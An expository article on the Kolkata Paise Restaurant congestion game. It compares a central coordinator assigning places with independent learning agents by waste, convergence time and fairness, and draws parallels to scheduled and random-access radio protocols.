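# Central assignment and independent learning in congestion games: what efficiency gains and what individual choice loses

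## The game of many agents and few places

The Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem (KPR) is a game-theory model of how a large number of people share a limited number of places when they cannot consult one another. Chakrabarti, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007), in *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization*, named it after the city's old Paise Restaurants, which sold very cheap lunches at a fixed price (the paisa is the smallest Indian coin). Day labourers walked to them in the lunch break to save the fare. Each kitchen cooked only a few plates, and a labourer who found too many others there went without lunch, because walking to another restaurant meant getting back late to work. Meanwhile, food went uneaten elsewhere. Nobody had a mobile phone to ask ahead, as Biswas, Sinha and Chakrabarti (2023) note in *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence*.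 The same pattern can occur in hospitals. Ghosh, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010), in *Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem*, describe patients who pass over the local hospital for one with a better reputation and find no bed there, while beds at the local hospital stay empty.

In the formal model, N agents choose among N restaurants, each of which cooks one meal a day. An agent is anyone or anything that makes a choice, such as a labourer, a driver or a computer program. Every day, all the agents choose at the same moment, and each goes to one restaurant. An agent who arrives alone eats. If several arrive, the restaurant feeds one of them at random and the rest go hungry until the next day. All meals cost the same, so price doesn't affect the choice. There are as many meals as agents, so everyone could eat every day, and agents go hungry only when several choose the same restaurant.

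Agents don't know how crowded each restaurant will be today, but they have some information about past crowds, and how much they have differs between papers. In the 2007 version they know the complete history, and Ghosh and colleagues also let everyone see how customers were distributed on earlier evenings. Biswas and colleagues tell each agent only the size of yesterday's crowd at the restaurant it went to. In the original, all agents agree on a ranking of the restaurants because some cooks are better than others, while many later studies treat every restaurant as equally good.

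### Why the game is hard

KPR is a congestion game, a game in which an option's payoff depends on how many agents choose it. Rosenthal (1973) introduced this class in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, and Kets (2007), in *The minority game*, lists road traffic, data packets in networks and foraging animals among the things such games can describe. KPR belongs to the class because of the random draw. When n agents choose a restaurant whose meal is worth u, each has a one in n chance of eating. Each agent's expected payoff is therefore u/n, which depends only on the value of the meal and the number of agents there.

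Rosenthal proved that every game in the class has at least one Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone, and "pure" means that each agent picks one option instead of choosing at random. An example with three agents and three equally good restaurants, A, B and C, shows why an equilibrium must exist. Suppose each meal is worth 1, and each restaurant scores 1 for its first visitor, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third. With all three agents at A, the total score is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 11/6. If one agent moves to B, its expected payoff rises from 1/3 to 1, a gain of 2/3, and the total also rises by 2/3, to 5/2. If another then moves to C, it gains 1/2, and the total rises by 1/2, to 3. The total always changes by exactly what the mover gains. So if agents move one at a time, and only when they gain by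 it, the total rises with every move. There are finitely many arrangements, so the moves must eventually stop, and they stop only when no agent can gain by moving, which is a Nash equilibrium.

Chakrabarti and colleagues showed that if the best meal in KPR is worth less than twice the worst, the pure equilibria of a single day's game are exactly the arrangements in which every agent has a restaurant to itself. An agent alone at the worst restaurant stays there because a certain meal is worth more to it than a half chance at the best one. If two agents share a restaurant, another must be empty, since there are as many restaurants as agents, and either of the two would do better by going there. The pure equilibria therefore waste no meals. Equilibria are not always this efficient in other congestion games. On roads, drivers in equilibrium can lose a good deal of time that a different pattern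 of routes would save.

Every pure equilibrium is perfect, but part of the problem is that there are too many of them. N agents can spread themselves over N restaurants in N^N ways, and N! of those ways give everyone a separate restaurant. That is 6 out of 27 for three agents and about one in 2,750 for ten, and the share keeps shrinking roughly as e^(−N). The rules don't specify which of the N! arrangements to aim for. In Kets's words, players "need to coordinate to differentiate", which seems to be harder than agreeing to do the same thing, because a shared expectation defeats itself. If all commuters believe that the others will take road A, nobody takes it. Harlalka and Griffin (2025), in *Multi-Group Dynamics with Tolerant Switching in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem*, call KPR an anti-coordination game for this reason and compare it to Chicken, in which two drivers head straight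 for each other and each wants to do the opposite of what the other does.

Timing explains the rest. Agents in KPR all move at once, so the orderly move from A to B to C never happens. Chakrabarti and colleagues tried a variant in which agents arrive one after another and a restaurant turns away anyone beyond a fixed queue length, who can then look elsewhere the same day. With a queue limit of one, every restaurant gets a customer. With a limit of two, so that a second person may wait for the same single plate, only 68% do, which is already close to the result with no limit. Most of the loss seems to come from agents having to commit to a restaurant before seeing where the others have gone.

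Repeating the game creates a further difficulty when the restaurants are ranked. An agent at the lowest-ranked restaurant has no reason to move today if everyone else stays where they are, but it has good reason to try for a better one tomorrow, and so do the others. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore expect a perfect arrangement, if the agents happen to reach one, to break up the next day. They grant that a small group could maintain it by punishing agents who deviate, but they think such coordination is unrealistic for large N.

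### Two older relatives

KPR grew out of a model in W. Brian Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Each week, 100 people decide, without conferring, whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them come. They know only the attendance in past weeks. If they all made the same forecast, it would be wrong, because they would all go or all stay home. Arthur therefore gave each simulated agent its own set of forecasting rules, and the agent followed whichever rule had recently been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating from week to week but averaged 60. Challet and Zhang simplified this model to the minority game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and those on the less popular side win. Afterwards, the players learn only which side won.

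*Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues, 2013) reviews El Farol, the minority game and KPR as one family. In El Farol, N people compete for L seats. In the minority game, L is half of N. In KPR, the number of options grows with the number of agents, and each option has room for one. A coordinator could therefore give everyone a place in KPR, but in El Farol would have to tell about 40 of the 100 people to stay at home.

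### Measuring waste and delay

KPR researchers score a way of playing by two numbers. The utilisation fraction, f, is the share of restaurants that serve someone in a round. Sinha and Chakrabarti (2019), in *Phase transition in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem*, write it as

f(t) = 1 − (1/N) Σ δ(n_i(t)),

where n_i(t) is the number of agents at restaurant i on day t, and δ equals 1 when that number is zero and 0 otherwise. In other words: count the empty restaurants, divide by N, and subtract the result from 1. Five restaurants with crowds of 2, 0, 1, 2 and 0 give f = 3/5. The remainder, 1 − f, is what they call social wastage. Because there are as many agents as restaurants, f is also the share of agents who eat that day.

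The convergence time, τ, is the number of rounds before f settles at its long-run level. Under most ways of playing, f keeps fluctuating, so Sinha and Chakrabarti count it as settled once it does not change on average over the next hundred rounds, within a preset margin of error.

Either number can mislead if taken alone. Biswas and colleagues compared two ways of learning from yesterday's crowd. With one of them f reached about 0.80 within some ten days, however many agents there were. With the other f reached 1, but only after about eN days, where e is roughly 2.718. In a city of 1,600 restaurants that comes to some 4,350 days, or nearly twelve years of lunches. Judged by f the slow method wins, and judged by τ the quick one does. (Agents who choose at random and never learn anything beat both on τ, since they have nothing to converge to and their τ is zero.)

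Neither measure shows who eats. An f of 0.80 could mean that everyone misses one lunch in five, or that the same fifth of the city never eats. Where the restaurants are ranked, even f = 1 doesn't show who gets the better food. Most of the headline figures in the KPR literature are values of f, so it is easy to overlook how the meals are distributed.

### What blind choice achieves

The usual yardstick is a city in which nobody learns. Every day each agent picks a restaurant at random, all N being equally likely. Take any one restaurant. A particular agent goes somewhere else with probability 1 − 1/N. The N agents choose independently, so all of them go somewhere else with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, and that is the chance that the restaurant stands empty. The same holds for every restaurant, so it is also the average share of restaurants that stand empty, and on average

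f = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N.

For three agents the chance of an empty restaurant is (2/3)³ = 8/27, which makes f equal to 19/27.

| Agents and restaurants (N) | Chance that a given restaurant is empty | f |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| N → ∞ | 1/e ≈ 0.368 | 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 |

The waste grows with N, but not by much once N passes ten or so. It also varies little from day to day. When Chakrabarti and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents over a million days, the daily values of f formed a bell curve around 0.63. In theory, the typical daily deviation with that many agents is about one percentage point.

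By the same reasoning, the chance that exactly m agents choose a given restaurant is 1/(e × m!) for large N. Out of every hundred restaurants, about 37 get no customers, 37 get one, 18 get two and 8 get three or more. So of the 63 people who eat, 37 have the restaurant to themselves and 26 win a draw. A labourer who works six days a week would miss a little over two lunches a week on average.

Spare capacity helps less than one might expect. With λN agents and N restaurants, the formula becomes f = 1 − e^(−λ). If there are half as many agents as restaurants (λ = 1/2), 39% of the restaurants get a customer, which feeds 79% of the agents. The other 21% go hungry even though there are two plates for every agent.

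Agents need not be foolish to waste food. If the restaurants are equally good and everyone else chooses at random, each restaurant offers the same odds, so no agent can do better than choosing at random too. Random choice by everyone is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, and it wastes more than a third of the food.

The figure of 0.63 depends on the rule that a crowded restaurant still serves one customer. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) defines KPR with a harsher rule, under which a restaurant with two or more customers serves none of them. Under random choice, f then tends to 1/e, about 0.37. The agents behave the same way in both versions, so a value of f is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

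### The dictator, and three answers

The other end of the scale is f = 1 with τ = 0, which an outside party can achieve by sending each agent to a different restaurant. KPR researchers call this party the dictator; Biswas and colleagues write of a "non-playing dictator", and Ghosh and colleagues use "social planner". "Coordinator" would be a plainer and less harsh name, since the party has no means of enforcement. The agents in the model follow its instructions, but whether real ones would is a separate question.

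The gap between 0.63 and 1 represents a lot of uneaten food, and people disagree about how to close it. Some would have a coordinator assign the places, because that fills every place from the first day. Others would let the agents choose for themselves and learn from experience, arguing, as Sinha and Chakrabarti do, that a dictated solution "is not acceptable" in a democracy. Still others would have the agents adopt a common rule, such as taking turns at the good restaurants, which each agent can follow without a coordinator.

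## The case for assigning every agent a place

Assigning the places takes a single instruction. The coordinator asks everyone to form a queue, in any order, and to go to the restaurant whose number matches their position in it. The next day everyone moves one restaurant along, and whoever was at the last one goes to the first. If the restaurants differ in quality, restaurant 1 is the best and the numbers follow the ranking. For four labourers, the first four days look like this:

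| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bina | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Chitra | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Dipak | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Every column contains each restaurant once, so every restaurant has exactly one customer every day and f equals 1. This is true from the first day, so τ is zero, and Sinha and Chakrabarti point out that it holds for any N. The assignment involves no chance, so f doesn't fluctuate and labourers can rely on lunch every day. Under random choice, about one in twenty would go hungry on all three days of any given three-day period.

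Agents who learn for themselves seem unable to match central assignment on both measures at once. Biswas and colleagues suspect, from simulations, that agents who remember only the previous day's crowd can never reach f = 1 in a time that stays finite as N grows. A coordinator can reach it in a time that does not depend on N.

Each row of the table also contains every restaurant once, so over four days everyone eats once at the best restaurant and once at the worst. With N restaurants this takes N days. Ghosh and colleagues call the rotation the "fair social norm". Ghosh, Chakrabarti and Chakrabarti (2009) observe in *Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem in Some Uniform Learning Strategy Limits* that no arrangement can satisfy everybody on a single evening, since all of them want the best restaurant. Over a full cycle, though, rotation gives agents the highest average payoff they can all receive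 equally. The day's meals have a fixed total value, so an equal share cannot exceed that total divided by N, which is the average each agent receives under rotation.

With 1,600 restaurants, a full cycle lasts more than four years, and Bina, who starts at the second-best restaurant, reaches the best one on day 1,600. Anyone who leaves the city before the cycle ends may get much more or much less than a fair share. The coordinator can reduce this problem by moving everyone in bigger steps, such as 601 restaurants a day. Each person then gets good, middling and poor lunches in the same week, and still visits all 1,600 restaurants once per cycle, because 601 and 1,600 have no common factor greater than 1.

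### Whether an agent would obey

The coordinator in KPR only gives instructions, so each agent is free to go elsewhere. If all the others obey, every other restaurant already has one customer, and an agent who switches to one has a half chance of eating. When the restaurants are equally good, nobody gains by switching, because they would give up a certain meal for half a chance of the same meal.

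If the restaurants are ranked, an agent is most tempted to leave its assigned restaurant for the best one. A meal at the best restaurant is worth u_1, and a meal at the assigned one is worth u_k. Disobeying is worth u_1/2, so the agent does better to disobey if u_1/2 exceeds u_k.

Suppose three agents are each assigned to a different restaurant, with meals worth 10, 8 and 6. The agent at the worst restaurant would stay, because moving to the best one would replace a certain 6 with an even chance of 10, worth 5 on average. If the worst meal were worth only 4, that agent would gain 1 on average by moving, but the agent assigned to the best restaurant would lose 5 on average and the meal worth 4 would go to waste.

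Chakrabarti and colleagues define the one-day game so that the best meal is worth less than twice the worst. A best meal worth 10 meets this condition when the worst is worth 6, but not when it is worth 4. In KPR as they define it, a day's assignment therefore needs no enforcement. Where the condition fails, the assignment is no longer an equilibrium, and the equilibria waste food. With meals worth 10, 8 and 4, two agents go to the best restaurant and one to the second-best. None of them gains by moving, and the worst of the three restaurants stands empty.

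The loss is similar in a larger city. Suppose that 100 restaurants offer meals worth 100, 99, 98 and so on down to 1. If everyone else follows the assignment, each of the 49 agents with meals worth less than 50 would rather try the best restaurant. They can't all gain by going there, because crowding would reduce everyone's chances. The one-day equilibrium has two agents at each of the 33 best restaurants, one at each of the next 34, and nobody at the 33 worst. So f is 0.67, only slightly better than random choice. The loss is smaller by value. The wasted meals are the worst ones, so the agents still get 89% of the total value.

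All of this depends on the rule that a crowded restaurant still feeds one customer. Under the harsher rule that Polenakis and colleagues use, an agent who disobeys gets nothing, so everyone has reason to obey, however bad the assigned meal.

### Patience and penalties

When the game repeats, rotation gives the agent at the worst restaurant a reason to accept that place, because it will be at the best one tomorrow. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much the agent values future payoffs and on what happens to the rotation if the agent disobeys today.

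The smallest case has two agents and two restaurants, with meals worth V1 and V2. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that an agent gives to tomorrow's lunch relative to today's, so that 0 means no thought for tomorrow and 1 means that both count equally. Banerjee, Mitra and Mukherjee (2017), in *Kolkata Restaurant Problem*, give the condition that δ must lie between (V1 − 2V2)/V1 and 1. One can derive the threshold by supposing that, after any disobedience, both agents go to the better restaurant every day from then on. Each then gets V1/2 a day on average. An agent due at the worse restaurant today therefore compares two streams:

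- If it obeys, it gets V2 today and V1 tomorrow, and then the same again, for a value of V2 + δV1 over each pair of days.
- If it disobeys, it gets V1/2 today and every day after, for a value of V1/2 + δV1/2 over each pair of days.

Obeying is better when δ is greater than (V1 − 2V2)/V1. For meals worth 10 and 4 the threshold is 0.2, so an agent obeys if it values tomorrow's lunch more than a fifth as much as today's. For meals worth 10 and 1 the threshold is 0.8, so the agent must be much more patient. If the worse meal is worth at least half as much as the better one, the threshold is zero or below and no patience is needed, which matches the one-day condition.

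The threat in this example is believable. Once the rotation has broken down, each agent prefers a 50% chance of 10 to a certain 4, so carrying out the punishment is in its own interest. Game theorists call such an arrangement a subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and the Cyclically Fair Norm* (Banerjee, Mitra and Mukherjee, 2013) constructs strategies that sustain the rotation in this way for a small number of agents, even where the equilibria of a single day are wasteful.

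Following the rotation gets harder with more agents, partly because the reward is further off. In the city of 100 restaurants, the agent at the 52nd gets a meal worth 49 today and must wait 49 days for the best one, with a worse lunch each day until then. Reversing the order moves the problem to the day an agent drops from the best restaurant to the worst. Ghosh and colleagues considered such a rotation and thought a short-sighted agent would find that drop hard to justify.

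Ending the rotation as a punishment also suits small groups better. Two agents would lose four units of food a day between them, but ending the rotation for a whole city because one labourer disobeyed would be absurd, and probably nobody would believe the threat. A coordinator can do better by fining the offender, who is easy to identify because every agent has an assigned place. If restaurant 37 is empty, the coordinator knows who should have been there. A fine larger than u_1/2 − u_k is enough to remove the temptation. That threshold is 1 when the meals are worth 10, 8 and 4, and as high as 49 in the city of 100 restaurants. The coordinator must then be able to enforce fines as well as give directions.

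### What the coordinator must have

The scheme assumes that every agent obeys. It also assumes that the coordinator has a correct headcount, an up-to-date list of places, and a way to reach every agent, and that any agent can use any place. The table gives f for a large city when a share q of the agents or restaurants does not meet one of these assumptions.

| What goes wrong | f | f if q = 0.1 | f if q = 0.5 |
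|---|---|---|---|
| A share q of agents don't turn up | 1 − q | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A share q of restaurants close without notice | 1 − q | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A share q of agents choose at random | 1 − q·e^(−q) | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| A share q of agents miss the order to move and go back to yesterday's restaurant | 1 − q(1 − q) | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Newcomers numbering qN choose at random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each agent is unable to reach a share q of the restaurants | 1 − q | 0.90 | 0.50 |

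Each no-show wastes one meal, because nobody else knows that the place is free. The scheme still beats random choice, which would fill only 39% of the restaurants if half the city stayed at home. Each closure also loses one meal, but knowing about it in advance wouldn't raise f, because the meal doesn't exist. The coordinator could only save people a wasted walk and spread the missed lunches among them.

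Newcomers leave f at 1, but f does not measure who gets the meals. If 100 unlisted people join 1,000 listed ones and pick restaurants at random, they win about 48 of the 1,000 meals, so about 48 listed people go hungry despite following the coordinator's assignments.

A broken channel does little damage to efficiency. A restaurant stands empty only if yesterday's customer moved on and today's didn't get the message, so f is lowest, at 0.75, when half the agents miss the order. If nobody gets the order, everyone goes back to yesterday's restaurant and f is still 1, but the rotation stops, so the assignment is no longer fair.

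The formula for agents who choose at random comes from Harlalka, Belmonte and Griffin (2023), in *Stability of Dining Clubs in the Kolkata Paise Problem*. They studied a "dining club" whose members agree to go to different restaurants while everyone else picks at random. The club raises f only slightly until most agents belong to it. If a fifth of the city joins, f rises from 0.63 to 0.64, whereas going from four fifths to everyone raises it from 0.84 to 1. A small club has little effect because its members avoid only one another, and most other diners are still choosing at random. Members always do better than outsiders if the restaurants are equally good. With half the city in the club, members eat on 79% of days and outsiders on 61%. In the model, agents gradually move to whichever group eats better, so the club grows until it includes everyone.

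That result can fail once members share food. Harlalka and colleagues let the club put aside part of each meal for members who missed out, and then let hungry outsiders pose as members to get some of it. If all of them do so, the club shrinks and disappears unless it starts with at least about 58% of the population.

Interchangeability is the only assumption whose failure can make a coordinator worse than having none. If each labourer can walk to only half the restaurants in the lunch break, a rotation that ignores distance sends people to places they can't reach half the time, so f is 0.50. If the labourers chose at random among the restaurants within reach, f would be about 0.63. A coordinator who doesn't know where people are therefore lowers f once more than about 37% of the restaurants are out of reach. If agents can reach every restaurant but prefer different ones, f stays at 1, although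 some of them would gladly swap.

### Scheduled and unscheduled radio

Radio networks put both approaches to work, and there the places are time slots on a shared channel. In time-division multiple access, or TDMA, each device has its own recurring slot. *Road Rules for Radio* (2025) gives air-traffic control as an example, because voice links there have to be reliable. The main alternative goes back to Norman Abramson's ALOHA protocol of 1970, in which a device simply sends whenever it has something to send. In the later slotted version it waits for the start of the next slot. Two signals in one slot normally destroy each other, as under the harsher KPR rule. (Sometimes the stronger signal gets through anyway, which engineers call the capture effect, and which is closer to the standard rule.)

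*Unsourced Random Access* (2025), a monograph on radio systems without central scheduling, gives the chance that a slot contains exactly one transmission as λe^(−λ), where λ is the average number of transmissions per slot. This is highest at λ = 1, where it equals 1/e. At best, 37% of the slots carry a message, while 37% are empty and 26% contain collisions. A full schedule carries a message in every slot, about 2.7 times as many. In standard KPR, a coordinator does only 1.6 times as well as random choice.

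Slotted ALOHA's throughput can also fall far below 1/e. Devices must resend messages that collide, and if they do so with a fixed probability, the backlog can grow until almost nothing gets through. A schedule avoids this collapse because it has no collisions.

Engineers have narrowed the gap considerably since 1970. According to the monograph, better ways of resolving collisions raise the best throughput to 0.4877, and no method can exceed 0.5683 as long as a collision destroys everything in the slot. Newer systems avoid that limit by having each device send several copies of its message in different slots. When the receiver decodes one copy, it subtracts the others from the slots where they collided. Throughput then reaches about 0.97 in theory and close to 0.8 in practice. Devices that listen before sending can also reach a throughput close to 1 if they can detect an idle channel quickly.

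A schedule wastes a slot whenever the device assigned to it has nothing to send, as *Road Rules for Radio* notes. If each device has something to send a fraction *a* of the time, a schedule uses a fraction *a* of its slots, which is less than slotted ALOHA at its best once *a* falls below 37%. If 10 devices out of 1,000 have a message, a full round of the schedule takes 1,000 slots, while random access at its best rate needs about 27 to collect the ten messages. *Dynamic Low Power Traffic Pattern for Energy Constrained Wireless Sensor Networks* (2025) describes the same tradeoff in sensor networks. Schedules generally perform better under heavy traffic, when unscheduled transmissions collide, but use their slots inefficiently under light traffic.

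The coordinator could give slots only to devices that ask for them, but asking takes time. *MAC-Gyver* (2026), which presents a scheduler for mobile networks, explains that a 5G device with new data may have to wait its turn to make a request, receive a small grant, and report how much data it has before it gets a slot for the data. Reported median round trips for such traffic on commercial 5G networks are 50 to 70 milliseconds. Reserving regular slots in advance removes the wait to make a request, but it suits only strictly periodic traffic, because irregular traffic wastes the reserved slots or misses them. The *MAC-Gyver* scheduler therefore learns to predict when a device will have data and grants the slot before the device asks. For huge numbers of sensors that rarely transmit, *Unsourced Random Access* calls central allocation "unacceptable" because of the signalling and delay.

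Measured gains can be modest. *Low-cost Parallel Transmission for Dense Indoor Data Collection with LoRaWAN* (2026) compared scheduled and standard versions of LoRaWAN, a long-range, low-power protocol for sensors, under nearly the same load. The scheduled version used 8.46% of the channel's capacity and the standard version used 6.49%. That is 30% more, even after counting the time the devices spent joining the network, synchronising their clocks and receiving their slots, but far less than 2.7 times as much.

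Devices can also reach a full schedule without central assignment. In Dester (2026), *Collision-Free Schedule Acquisition through Slotted ALOHA*, each device sends at random until a message gets through, then keeps that slot in every later round. When each round has exactly as many slots as devices, the time until every device has a slot grows with the square of the number of devices. In simulations, this took an average of about 605 slots (19 rounds) for 32 devices and 2,021 slots (32 rounds) for 64. Over 256 rounds, the 32 devices delivered 97% as many messages as they would have with a schedule in place from the start. Dester assumes a fixed number of devices, synchronised slots, and a message always waiting at every device. Under those conditions, which also suit a coordinator best, the coordinator's advantage is the start-up time it saves.

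## The case for letting agents learn on their own

Advocates of independent learning hope that agents in less tidy settings can spread out as well as Dester's radio devices did. Part of their case is practical. Sharma, Anamika and colleagues (2017), in *The Saga of KPR*, point out that with very many agents it may be "prohibitively expensive" to work out in advance who should go where in every contingency. Chakrabarti and Ghosh (2016), in *Improving Server Utilization in a Distributed Computing Set-up with Independent Clients*, make a similar point about client computers that send jobs to servers. The rounds are so short that even looking up what the other clients did last time could be impractical, so each client uses only its own record of accepted and refused jobs.

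When agents learn on their own, nobody has to keep count of them or send each one instructions. A labourer who finds a restaurant closed goes elsewhere the next day. Each agent also makes its own choice every day, and Sinha and Chakrabarti think people in a democracy would insist on that.

How much food this wastes depends on how the agents learn. KPR researchers mostly study this with Monte Carlo simulations. A computer plays the game day after day, drawing random numbers for the agents' choices, and the researchers average f over many days or runs.

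### Avoiding yesterday's crowd

The best-known learning rule comes from Ghosh and colleagues. If n agents visited a restaurant yesterday, each of them returns today with probability 1/n and otherwise picks one of the other restaurants at random. An agent who was alone always returns, and one who was in a crowd of two returns half the time.

On average, one member of each crowd comes back, the right number for a restaurant that serves one plate. But because the members decide separately, the number varies. In a crowd of two, exactly one returns half the time, both return a quarter of the time, and neither returns a quarter of the time, which leaves the restaurant empty unless a newcomer turns up.

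Ghosh and colleagues estimate the long-run result by ignoring crowds of three or more. Let a be the share of restaurants that are empty. There are as many agents as restaurants, so a must also be the share with two customers. Each pair loses one member on average, so the agents on the move number aN. They spread evenly over the city and reach a share a of the empty restaurants, which fills a² of all restaurants. Meanwhile, a quarter of the pairs' restaurants lose both customers, and movers refill a share a of those on the same day, so the newly empty ones come to (a/4)(1 − a). The system is steady when the two are equal:

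a² = (a/4)(1 − a), which gives a = 1/5 and f = 0.80.

In the simulations, each crowd size of three or more occurred at no more than 3% of restaurants, so ignoring these crowds causes little error. With them included, about 20% of restaurants are empty, 62% have one customer, 16% have two and 2% have more.

The calculation uses only shares of the city, so the city's size affects neither the result nor the speed. From a random start, it gives an f of about 0.63, 0.70, 0.73 and 0.75 on the first four days, then a slower climb towards 0.80. Biswas and colleagues simulated cities of 100 to 51,200 agents, with 30 runs for each size, and found τ to be about 8 at every size. Sinha and Chakrabarti put τ at about 5 and f at 0.795.

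A different fifth of the city goes hungry each day, so over a long period everyone eats on about 80% of days. If the agents happened to spread out perfectly, each would be alone and would stay put. Three agents reach this arrangement within a few days, but the chance that a large city does is negligible.

Polenakis and colleagues give a range of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 for learners, but the crowd-avoiding pattern would score about 0.62 under their harsher rule.

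### Why moving less fills more places

Sinha and Chakrabarti studied a version in which agents return with probability 1/n^α. The original rule has α equal to 1. When α is smaller, agents are more likely to return to a crowded place, and fewer places stand empty in the long run.

This is because a restaurant with two customers empties only if both leave, whereas an empty one fills as soon as one mover finds it. If agents become half as likely to leave, pairs vacate restaurants a quarter as often but movers find empty ones half as often, so fewer restaurants are empty. The table extends Ghosh and colleagues' calculation and, like it, ignores crowds of three or more.

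| α | Chance that one of a pair returns | Chance that both leave | Long-run f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.005 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.997 |

The gain takes longer to arrive because fewer agents are moving. In Sinha and Chakrabarti's simulations, with up to 4,000 agents, the waste 1 − f shrank in proportion to α^0.80 as α fell, and τ grew in proportion to α^−1.18. Cutting α to a tenth would therefore divide the waste by about six, much as in the table, and multiply τ by about 15.

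Biswas and colleagues round these results to f = 1 − α and τ = 1/α. These formulas describe fairly well how the two quantities scale when α is close to zero, but they can't be taken literally for larger values. At α = 1, the first formula gives f = 0, while the simulations give about 0.80.

At α = 0, nobody ever moves, so f stays at its first-day value of 0.63. As α falls toward zero, f approaches 1, but the time needed to settle grows without limit. Sinha and Chakrabarti treat this as a phase transition, like those in physical materials, which also take longer to settle as they near the critical point.

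Restricting where agents can go has a similar effect. When displaced agents could move only to one of four neighbouring restaurants on a grid, f rose to 0.844 and τ to about 12. With six neighbours in three dimensions, f was 0.814 and τ was 6. Sinha and Chakrabarti don't explain the improvement, but it may occur because two agents who abandon a restaurant are still next to it the following day, so one of them can return.

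### Letting the winner stay

The crowd-avoiding rule wastes food because a whole crowd can leave at once. Biswas and colleagues prevent this with a "greedy" version, in which whoever ate yesterday always returns and the others in the crowd follow the old rule. Once a restaurant has had a customer, it always has one, so f never falls and eventually reaches 1.

The last few places take a very long time to fill. Suppose k agents are still unplaced and k restaurants are still empty. An unplaced agent has usually just lost a draw against one other agent, so it tries somewhere new with probability 1/2. The new restaurant is empty with probability about k/N, so the agent finds a place that day with probability about k/2N. With k such agents, the chance that one succeeds is about k²/2N a day, and the next match takes about 2N/k² days.

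When only one agent is left, the wait averages 2N days. With two left it is N/2, and with three it is 2N/9. Adding up all the waits gives

2N (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 2N × π²/6 ≈ 3.3N.

Biswas and colleagues report eN, or about 2.7N, from 30 runs for each city size, with results plotted up to N = 6,400. They justify the constant e by noting that under random choice a restaurant has a 1/e chance of getting exactly one customer. But hardly anyone is choosing at random by the time the last places fill, so e is better treated as a fitted constant than a derived one. Run times also vary widely because they depend so much on the luck of the last agent. The sum above implies a standard deviation of about 2N for a single run and about 0.4N for the average of 30. It also implies a median of about 2.7N days, which is close to the fitted value, although the mean is higher. Both the fitted value and the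 sum make τ proportional to N.

But τ measures the wait for the last agent, and most of the gain comes much sooner. If a share x of the agents is unplaced, x falls by about x²/2 a day, so getting down to x takes a little under 2/x days, however large the city is. Greedy learners should pass 0.80 on about the fifth day, 0.90 after about two weeks, 0.95 after about five weeks and 0.99 after roughly 200 days. They are ahead of the crowd-avoiding agents from the second day onwards, so a city would do better with the greedy rule even in the first week, although the crowd-avoiding rule has a much shorter τ (about 8 days against thousands).

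Agents go hungry fairly evenly before everyone has a place, because an unplaced agent who joins an occupied restaurant may win the draw and displace its customer. Biswas and colleagues found that in large cities, by the day everyone eats, the unluckiest agent had eaten on about ten percentage points fewer days than the luckiest. They would predict 4,350 days to reach that point with 1,600 restaurants, so the unluckiest agent would miss about 435 more lunches than the luckiest.

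The same arithmetic shows roughly how well learners cope with change. Suppose that one restaurant in a thousand closes every day and a new one opens elsewhere. With greedy learners, f would settle at about 0.96, where as many agents find a place each day as are newly displaced. If one in a hundred closed every day, f would be about 0.87. A coordinator who heard of each closure by the next morning would lose only the places that closed that day. At the lower closure rate, a coordinator who never updated the list would fall below 0.96 after about six weeks. So adaptability is a strong argument for learning mainly where the coordinator's information would be out of date.

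### Can independent learners ever fill every place quickly?

Biswas and colleagues suggest that agents who remember only one day can reach perhaps 0.80 at best, in about ten days. They say they have no theoretical argument yet.

There is an informal argument that such agents can't fill every restaurant quickly. Nobody visited the restaurants that were empty yesterday, so no agent's memory of that day includes them. The last hungry agent can find the last empty restaurant only by chance, which takes a number of days proportional to N in a city of N restaurants. Still, the limit of 0.80 looks too pessimistic, given how early the greedy rule passes it.

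The conjecture also depends heavily on what the agents can see. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe another rule for equally good restaurants. Agents who ate return to the same restaurant, and the others choose among the restaurants that were empty the day before. They say everyone has a place within N + 1 days, but it should normally take far fewer. When k agents choose at random among k empty restaurants, about k/e stay empty, so the number of agents without a meal falls by almost two thirds each day. A city of 1,600 would need about eight days and a city of a million about fifteen.

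Biswas and colleagues concede that agents who remember every restaurant's crowd on every past day can reach f = 1 in a time of order log N. Because log N also grows without bound as N does, the conjecture could be extended to cover such agents. For any real city, though, the difference between eight and fifteen days hardly matters, while the difference between 5,280 days (3.3 × 1,600) and 3.3 million is enormous.

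The slow learners, then, mostly lack a list of yesterday's empty restaurants. Somebody would have to compile and publish it, which removes part of the advantage of having no centre, but they would not have to tell anyone where to go. The agents don't need a long memory, since yesterday's list is enough.

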